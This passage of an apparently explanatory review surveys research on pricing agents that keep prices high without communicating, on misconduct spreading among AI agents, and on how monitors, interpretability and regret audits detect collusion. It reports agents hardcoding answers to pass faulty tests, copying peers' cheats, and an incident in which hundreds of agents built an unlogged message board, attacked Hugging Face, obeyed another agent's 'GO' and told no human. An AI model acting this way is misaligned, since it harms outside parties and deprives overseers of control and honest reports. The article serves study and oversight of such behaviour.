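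Calvano's sellers used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the long-run profit each possible price is likely to bring, given the prices in the previous round. It starts by trying prices largely at random and corrects the table as it goes. Nobody programmed the sellers to cooperate, but their prices ended up well above the competitive level. If one seller cut its price, the other cut too, and then both raised their prices again.

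But Q-learning is very slow. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues trained Q-learning sellers until their preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changes its prices once a day would need more than 270 years for those rounds alone. Other economists have argued that such algorithms sometimes charge high prices only because they stop experimenting too early. There is some evidence from real markets, though. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, whose margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

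A language model can start setting prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both firms for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was a program. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and could leave itself notes for the next round.

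Both firms soon charged more than the competitive price. When the instructions repeated that profit came first, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned instead that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was about $1.69. The agents with the first set of instructions also said this every time the researchers asked, so the reminder changed the price without adding new information. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, and the average price was $1.79.

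In another 2024 study, which Lee summarises, language models acting as rival firms chose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one good more cheaply than its rival, and each withdrew from the other. Companies that agree to divide a market do the same, but some of this specialisation would happen under ordinary competition.

### Sellers with different goals or information

In these experiments, both sellers usually ran on the same model with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices persist when the sellers differ. They used a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the same market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each combination of sellers. They told "patient" sellers to value a dollar of next round's profit at 95 cents today, and impatient sellers to value it at nothing.

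| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
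| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The results for patience and information fit the theory of repeated pricing, in which a seller avoids undercutting its rival only if it cares about later profits and expects the rival to notice. They also fit the simpler explanation that an agent can't copy a price it can't see, and has no reason not to undercut if it is told to ignore the future.

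The difference in patience was also extreme, because few real firms place no value on next month's profit. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the milder instruction that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price stayed at about $1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Ordinary differences in patience between firms may therefore do little to lower prices.

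Keppo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and differences between the sellers mattered less. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. They still charged 36% more when one was impatient and 42% more when one couldn't see its rival's prices.

A language model and a Q-learner failed to settle on a stable price when paired, but a customer would still have paid more than under competition. Keppo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this pairing disrupts coordination entirely. The 8% in the table for this pairing is based on the lower of the two prices in the last round, whereas the figures for pairs that settled use an average.

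The table makes adding sellers look more effective than it was, because it compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and works out at about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the increases are 46%, 23% and 15%, so four sellers overcharged by about as much as two did. But a monopolist would also charge more with four products to sell than with two. The four sellers raised prices about two fifths of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with nearly three quarters for the two sellers.

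### Markets with several models

Competing shops are likely to buy pricing tools from different companies. Lee tested combinations of four language models in a market with four sellers that couldn't communicate. The models were each developer's cheapest, set to reason as little as possible: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

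With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. In the table, a profit score of 0% means the sellers earned what they would have by competing, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist. A seller can score below zero by charging so much that customers stop buying.

| Models in the market | Profit score | Average score of the same models in uniform markets | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
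|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | – | $1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 72% | – | $2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | – | $1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | – | $2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | $2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | $1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | $2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | $1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | $1.55 | 3 |
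| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | $1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | $1.41 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Across all the runs, mixed markets scored 31% and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. On Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from the uniform ones after allowing for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single row. A 2026 study that Lee cites also found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

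Much of the pattern comes from the sellers' opening prices. Every Gemini seller in every run began at exactly $3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Because Gemini started higher, markets with Gemini sellers usually settled at a higher price. When all four models competed, the three besides Gemini pulled the price down, and half of the runs ended close to the competitive price.

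The identical opening prices show that sellers can charge the same without reacting to one another. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at the opening $3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. Adding Claude sellers made this overpricing rarer, which partly explains why the two models earned so much together. Customers in the mixed markets paid less than in the all-Gemini markets but more than in the all-Claude ones.

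Customers could also face high prices when sellers' profit scores were low. The all-GPT markets had the lowest profit scores, but their average price was well above what a monopolist would charge. GPT sellers kept moving toward one another's latest prices, and in 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted to around $3. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in almost any market.

Gemini also earned less than the sellers that followed it. In its markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek sellers a profit score of 87%, against 59% for Gemini. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, the one that charged less also earned more. A regulator looking for the firm that pushed prices up might therefore find one that gained little from it, while a rival that never raised its price made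 more.

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it buys. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full list of past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and set the odds of charging each price every 25 or 50 rounds. When these agents competed with one another, prices fell close to cost.

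When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different set-ups, both sellers' prices sometimes stayed above cost. One agent set a high price, its rival charged a little less, and the first occasionally cut its price to win customers back. Most of the simpler learning algorithms they tested eventually competed, though many took hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

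High prices alone don't show that a seller would retaliate if a rival undercut it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for retaliation by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. For example, both sellers charge $1.81, and one is forced down to $1.63 in the copy. If its rival then charges $1.63 in the copy but still $1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full.

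Even a seller that cared only about today's profit would respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price, by roughly 30% to 45% as much. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the rival did not gain overall from its cut. Q-learning sellers met both conditions. They lowered their own price by 1.3 times as much as the rival had, and the rival lost money.

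Tran and Yu tested nine language models in the pricing game without extra training, and only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, but its prices looked like a cartel's in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues got high average prices from the same model, but they ran it for 300 rounds. Tran and Yu stopped after 100, when prices in two sessions were still falling.

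Lee's results also suggest that sellers rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini sellers cut their price in response to a new undercut 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time.

If a seller's price tends to follow its rival's price from the previous round, that is only weak evidence of a cartel. Fish and colleagues saw this pattern in their GPT-4 sellers and thought the sellers were punishing each other. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had told to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish anyone.

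Fish and colleagues have better evidence that the sellers were trying to avoid a price war. They rewound their experiments to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran that round again. The agent charged about four cents more than it had the first time. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The effect was small, and only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

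In Tran and Yu's tests, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. High prices could therefore last because agents wrongly expect a price cut to start a price war, as long as neither seller tests that expectation.

A test that forces a single price cut could miss a seller that punishes only repeated cheating. Tran and Yu also tested few of the most capable models, and in the pricing game they tested only GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning. A newer or stronger model might punish more often.

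### How training can produce a cartel

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its cost and ignore its rival, which kept prices near the competitive level. Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high, because the rival would copy any cut. Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

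They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The model trained against the copying rival and the one trained against the undercutting rival both settled on prices of about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Although their prices and profits were similar, the two pairs responded differently when one seller was forced to cut its price by 10%. In the first pair, the other seller ignored the cut, so cheating was profitable. In the second, the other seller matched it, and the cheating seller lost money.

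Even the second kind of cartel was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The small model also never learned to start a costly price war, although a war would have stopped the undercutting rival and earned more. It almost never tried one, so it had no chance to learn that a war worked.

Algorithms that trade in financial markets can also earn cartel-like profits without punishing one another. In research from the Wharton School, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied Q-learning traders that had access to an asset's true value. Such a trader can profit by buying when the price is too low, but each order pushes the price toward the true value. If all the informed traders trade less, they earn more in total.

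According to Tran and Yu's summary, the Wharton researchers found two causes. When there was little random trading by others, the algorithms punished a trader who traded too much. When there was a lot of it, a large order could lose money through bad luck, and the algorithm then stopped placing them.

Tran and Yu found the second cause in their own version of the market. The traders showed most of a cartel's restraint, but when one was forced to trade more, it made more money and the others didn't react. Traders that cared only about the current round held back even more, so fear of retaliation couldn't be the reason. The restraint disappeared when the algorithm could also learn from what the orders it didn't place would have earned.

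### Different causes, different remedies

If sellers keep prices high because they expect punishment, a regulator could make price cuts harder for rivals to see. Keppo and colleagues connect their result on information to the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, a company whose rental software used competitors' private data. The delay in publishing banks' Libor submissions similarly made it harder for banks to see what their rivals were doing. But a regulator can restrict private data much more easily than it can stop a shop's software from reading the prices on a rival's website.

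Keppo and colleagues suggest that governments encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm, which might help if prices are high because similar models make similar choices. But Lee found that replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the average price from $1.51 to $1.82. A regulator would need to know how particular models behave together, and that could change with every new release.

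Clearer instructions might also help, but the evidence conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, most pairs charged only a few cents above cost, well below the normal competitive price. The 2026 study of mixed pairs that Lee cites found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written ban did not. A firm that profits from high prices also has little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator would struggle to check that it had.

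If high prices come from poor learning, hiding rivals' prices or using a mix of models may do little to lower them. A firm could instead test its agent against price cuts before using it. This would sometimes be in the firm's interest, since a Gemini seller stuck at $3.00 was losing money, as was any seller that held back from a price cut nobody would have punished. But a firm that trained its agent to cope with undercutting rivals might accidentally produce one that keeps prices high when it meets a copy of itself.

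## Does misconduct spread through a population of AI agents?

The Gemini pricing agents that all opened at $3.00 had not copied one another, and agents running on the same model can also misbehave alike without copying. A large number of offenders is therefore even weaker evidence of contagion among AI agents than it was among banks. But experimenters can rerun the same situation without contact between the agents, which investigators of the banks could not do.

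### The same choice without any contact

Anthropic found several cases of this similarity among its own models. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although Anthropic had not suggested a subject.

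These coincidences were harmless, but others could do damage. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Like the banks that understated their borrowing costs, each agent had its own reason to do this and did not need to learn it from another.

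Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on its models. Still, it expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### The message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some agents found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and private reasoning for six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

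Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they got those answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the scoring program, and many were also looking for solutions.

The attack grew quickly on 11 July. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. Hundreds then dropped other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

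That agent cited both its peers' conduct and the impossible task, but only the first points to contagion. The impossible task was a common cause, and apparently a strong one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

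The agents didn't need one another's example to start a message board, either. They built one in May, during training. OpenAI wiped it in early July while repairing the service, and agents built new ones within days. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had started a different one five hours earlier. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model, whose training had sometimes rewarded improvising ways to message other agents. OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together.

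### What the agents took from one another

The clearest case of copying on the board was harmless. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox there, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. About eight hours after that, another agent looked at one of the new mailboxes and made its own in the same form. In its reasoning, it described this as a new convention. Without the agents' reasoning, an investigator might have thought all the later mailboxes were copies of the first.

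There is also a fairly clear case of one agent changing another's mind about the attack. An agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems had paused, reasoning that its task did not cover harming an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no authority to give it. This looks more like obedience than imitation, and OpenAI says its agents were too ready to accept goals from one another.

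*Interactive Alignment* (2026) cites the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer as evidence of cultural transmission. One agent passed the belief on, and its successors accepted it. A shared mistake is often good evidence of copying, as when two students give the same odd wrong answer. But the agents had read the same published paper about the test, so several could have misunderstood it independently.

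Wijk and his co-authors had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. An agent that joined to solve its own problem could still have got the idea from the board, so these numbers don't rule out spread between agents, even though they seem to suggest a common cause.

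Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical." Others objected to particular tactics, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. But a search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

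It is hard to say how much of this would happen in ordinary use, because the models had reduced safeguards against hacking and the tests ran without the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

Anderson raises the more basic problem that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the others' example may have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. The researchers had records only of agents that had used the board, so they could not compare them with similar agents that never saw it. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part, for most of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

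### Planting a cheat

A controlled experiment can supply the missing comparison group. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) suggests separately measuring how often an agent breaks a rule with no example to copy, how readily others follow, and how often they stop and correct themselves. It hypothesizes that agents seldom start a harmful shortcut but often continue one that reaches them as another agent's plan.

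*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how readily agents follow others into misconduct, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer it expected.

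When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which marked code that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably exaggerates the contagion, because it seems to come from teams that filled their own records while working on the same problem. If some problems were more tempting than others, cheats would cluster in certain teams even if no agent copied another. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by writing the record in advance and changing only the number of accepted cheats in it.

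| OpenAI model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example was enough to cause most of the increase. For GPT-4.1, this fits the hypothesis that agents seldom start cheating but readily follow others who do. Luna cheated often even without an example, probably because the team's instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to Luna agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not given the sentence, 4 cheated. A sentence given to every agent at once can therefore cause widespread cheating that looks like contagion.

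The agents seem to have copied both because the label suggested that cheating was allowed and because the code showed them how to do it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

The source of the example mattered less. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Much of this spread may therefore come from a general tendency to reuse whatever has worked, rather than a specific tendency to copy peers.

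### From neighbour to neighbour

An agent that copies a planted cheat shows only that cheating can spread one step. To test whether it would spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the record did not label anything as accepted.

On one problem, with the honest agents silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across all networks given that problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent followed the planted cheater in any of 3,055 attempts, so the problem itself evidently mattered a great deal. In a related experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, although they had no cheat to copy. None of the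 155 agents in similar teams with an empty record cheated.

Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings, which held the share of agents in the networks who cheated to 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheating as accepted. In smaller teams, 82% of agents then cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record had left the cheating unlabelled.

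One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general, because another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### What one teammate says

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether a teammate's remark alone could influence an agent. They formed 420 teams of three agents and gave each agent a different impossible task, so that it could not copy a solution. They told each agent in its instructions that it had already failed three times. A scripted fourth teammate then said nothing, said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or said it had cheated and that "everyone does it".

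| Model | Cheated with a silent teammate | With an honest teammate | With a cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

Most of the cheating here came from a common cause, not from agents influencing one another, since 63% of agents cheated even though their teammate said nothing. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents did not read their teammate's messages, and 86% of them had written the expected answer into their code before the teammate posted.

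The teammate could make a difference only to a model that cheated some but not all of the time. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi together cheated 80% of the time with a silent teammate, 88% with a cheating one and 64% with an honest one. DeepSeek accounts for most of both changes. The honest teammate had the larger effect, whereas honest colleagues did not seem to improve the conduct of financial advisers in the American merger study.

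The effect of a bad example was far smaller than in Vaid's experiments, where agents could see working code and a label showing that the system had accepted it. Ozer and his co-authors gave their agents only a sentence or two. Their agents were also under more pressure, so many of them would have cheated without a bad example.

Some agents copied the teammate's excuse as well as its cheating. Of the agents that cheated after hearing the cheating teammate, 13.7% described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated after hearing nothing. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", and a DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice". Both based this supposed norm on one teammate's remark. This is the closest these experiments come to a norm of misconduct among agents, though an agent's stated reason may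 not be what caused its behaviour.

The cheating did not clearly spread any further. Agents rarely posted in the team chat, so the others had little to read there. Among the DeepSeek agents, 30 of the 46 that read a post by another ordinary agent cheated (65%), compared with 15 of the 25 that could have read such a post but did not (60%).

### Ideas that agents pass on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that an idea passed between agents could spread through a small group and divert it from its work, sometimes towards harmful goals. Agents that had picked up a harmful idea discussed converting or "purging" those that hadn't. Some of these discussions involved only agents that had picked up the idea later, so the interest in recruiting others did not depend on the agent that introduced it.

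In the groups that wrote code together, constant messages could keep reinforcing the idea. Spreading on the open internet would be harder, because the idea would have to survive after an agent's working memory was gone. According to Anderson, the researchers found the risk easy to reduce at present. He adds that this may be partly because it is hard to invent an idea that would spread in a real population of agents.

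A filter can look for ideas that agents state openly, but some influences are less visible. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which "subliminal" prompts spread biases from agent to agent. Anderson says these prompts work through hidden associations and expects them to be much harder to filter or monitor.

He also cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of AI agents often behave less ethically than the same model does alone. This can happen without one agent learning bad conduct from another, because an organisation can split up a harmful job so that each agent sees only an innocent-looking part. A hacking group did this with Claude in 2025.

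### No career, but a shared workspace

Unlike traders, agents start with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them, as Anthropic notes. On the OpenAI message board, however, agents developed partial substitutes for reputation and memory. They used fixed names, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

They also held one another to promises. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might produce useful information for the rest. One agreed and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to "please honor commit", and it apparently went ahead, reasoning that "continuity and fairness" required it. This resembles the loyalty of the currency dealers who protected one another against their own banks. But many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would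 disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose, like a Libor submitter doing a favour on a day when the submitter's bank had no money at stake.

A trader can take a habit to a new employer, but an agent usually forgets everything when its session ends. Vaid tested how this forgetting affects cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the gap fell from 38 percentage points to 7.

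Shared workspaces can partly make up for this lack of memory. The agent that started the main OpenAI board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time left. The newcomer went on to direct the work of hundreds of other agents. This handover resembles the one at UBS after the yen trader left, but an agent that posted a discovery on the board could reach hundreds of others within hours, far faster than the trader could build his network.

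Agents on the same model also share whatever their training has taught them. A bank can dismiss the trader who taught others to cheat, but when OpenAI wiped the first message board, the next agents had the same tendencies and soon built another. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also used public code sites to coordinate across tests run by the UK AI Security Institute.

Training can also spread misconduct without any messages between agents. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and that serious unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. When training rewards a trick used by a few agents, later copies of the model may inherit it and can then all misbehave independently at the same time.

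## Which detection methods carry over to AI agents?

An investigator who looks for contact between copies of one model will find none if they all misbehave independently. Agents that do talk to one another, however, can leave a fuller record than the bank traders did.

### Logs and who reads them

Banks kept their traders' chats, but a company that runs AI agents can store much more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends logging every message with its time and route, every price or bid, and everything an agent saves to memory or reads from it. But agents may find a channel that nobody thought to log. OpenAI's agents, for example, turned a service for installing software into a message board.

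An AI model may also have to read the logs, because there may be too many for people to read. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in this role. The agents in the study work in teams that divide up software tasks, meetings or hospital transfers, and each team should get the best result for everyone. Collusion here means that some members secretly pursue an aim of their own. This is closer to the currency dealers who protected one another against their own banks than to price-fixing between firms.

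In one experiment, researchers told some agents to collude and gave them a private channel. A monitor running on the same model read the channel and posted anything suspicious where the whole team could see it. Over 40 pairs of runs, this cut the colluders' average advantage over their teammates from 3.8 points to 0.4, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1 points. The monitor knew which channel to read, which a real investigator might not.

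Agents' messages do not reliably show what they do. Nakamura and colleagues also gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and repeated this with 19 models. Another model scored the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The scores rose by about half a point on average, but the pairs did not reliably gain at their teammates' expense. A monitor that read only the messages would therefore have flagged some agents that did no harm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) found that reading an agent's stated reasoning can also miss actual collusion.

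Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms at this scale. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) sets its monitors to raise an alarm in at most one of every hundred honest discussions. The honest discussions include some that look suspicious, such as those in which agents coordinate harmlessly in private or refuse an instruction to collude. Suppose a company's agents hold a million conversations a day, 100 of them collusive, and the monitor catches 90 of those. At that rate, it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

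Developers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model that produces its words, a kind of evidence bank investigators didn't have. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes tests in which one method of this kind caught every case of hidden messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For other collusion, a single check was not reliable enough at that rate. The researchers had told these agents to collude, and their further experiments left it unclear whether the method would work on agents that started colluding on their own. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a regulator would normally have to get from the developer.

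### Could the seller have earned more?

Tacit collusion leaves no messages to read, so an investigator has to start from prices. To screen Libor, economists needed some idea of what honest figures would have looked like. For pricing programs, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes measuring regret, the difference between what a seller earned and what it could have earned at other prices.

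A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given its rivals' prices. A cartel member has high regret because it keeps its price high when cutting it would earn more today. The market in the Brazilian study, where each unit costs $2 to make, is an example.

| Both firms charge | Profit per firm | Best price against that rival | Profit at the best price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $3,200 | $6.00 | $3,200 | $0 |
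| $7 | $3,500 | $6.25 | $3,612.50 | $112.50 |
| $8 | $3,600 | $6.50 | $4,050 | $450 |

The calculation ignores any price war that a price cut might start. Hartline and his co-authors exclude it because fear of retaliation holds a cartel together, and an auditor who allowed for that fear would be excusing the cartel.

The auditor doesn't need to find an agreement or read the program's code, and a seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do. But sellers that overcharge by mistake, such as the Gemini agents that got stuck at $3.00, would also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this. They think it is reasonable to require every seller to use an algorithm that can pass, since such algorithms already exist.

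The test also checks each price separately, because an average can hide signs of collusion. Suppose customers value a product at anything up to $1. One seller recognises the customers who value it least and charges them 30 cents. It charges everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. No single price charged to everyone would have earned the seller more, so it would pass a simpler test. But it would have earned more by charging 60 cents wherever it charged 66, which suggests it was holding back from competing for those customers.

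An auditor usually sees only what a seller sold at the price it charged. To show what would have happened at other prices, the seller has to try them at random occasionally and record the probability of choosing each one. This can take a lot of data. If the seller has ten possible prices and picks one at random a tenth of the time, the researchers' formula requires about 1.7 billion rounds for 95% confidence and a margin of error of a tenth of the highest price. A program that changed its price every second would need more than 50 years.

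The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far less. The 5% error rate is a target that the auditor sets in advance, and it comes from theory rather than trials in real markets.

A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), drops the requirement that the seller try every price. The auditor instead assumes the worst about prices the seller never charged. A larger number of honest sellers can pass this version, including those that avoid certain prices for their own reasons.

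Besides the pricing data, the auditor still needs ordinary evidence of roughly what the product costs to make. In the table, $8 is too high for a firm with costs of $2 but the right price for a firm with costs of $5. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The sellers' measured regret was high when the auditor had an accurate range for their costs, but low when the range extended far above the true figure.

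Audits of one seller at a time can also miss coordination between several, according to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). But comparing sellers with one another produces more false alarms, because honest sellers already behave alike. The researchers studied 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. To keep false alarms to 5%, a test had to ignore any pair of bidders whose unexplained bids had a correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, where 1 means the bids move in perfect step. Collecting more data did not lower this threshold.

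Some apparent competitors had the same operator, since 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market, which they think is more feasible than proving a conspiracy from bids.

### Regret in a team

Nakamura and colleagues apply the idea of regret to groups. They compare the team's total result with the best it could have achieved. They also calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, and compare the average for suspected colluders with the average for the other agents. If the suspects could have earned one more point on average and the others four more, the suspects had an advantage of three points.

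When the researchers told pairs of agents to favour themselves, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. It rose in 11 when they only provided a private channel, and the average change in that case was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4.1-mini did show a significant rise over 50 runs, but the researchers had chosen it for closer study because its first results looked suspicious.

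To use this measure, an auditor has to know the best possible result and which agents to suspect. The researchers knew both because they had designed the tasks and picked the pairs. A company that gives its own agents a well-defined job might know the best possible result, but a regulator looking at a market would usually know neither.

### Asking the program what it would do

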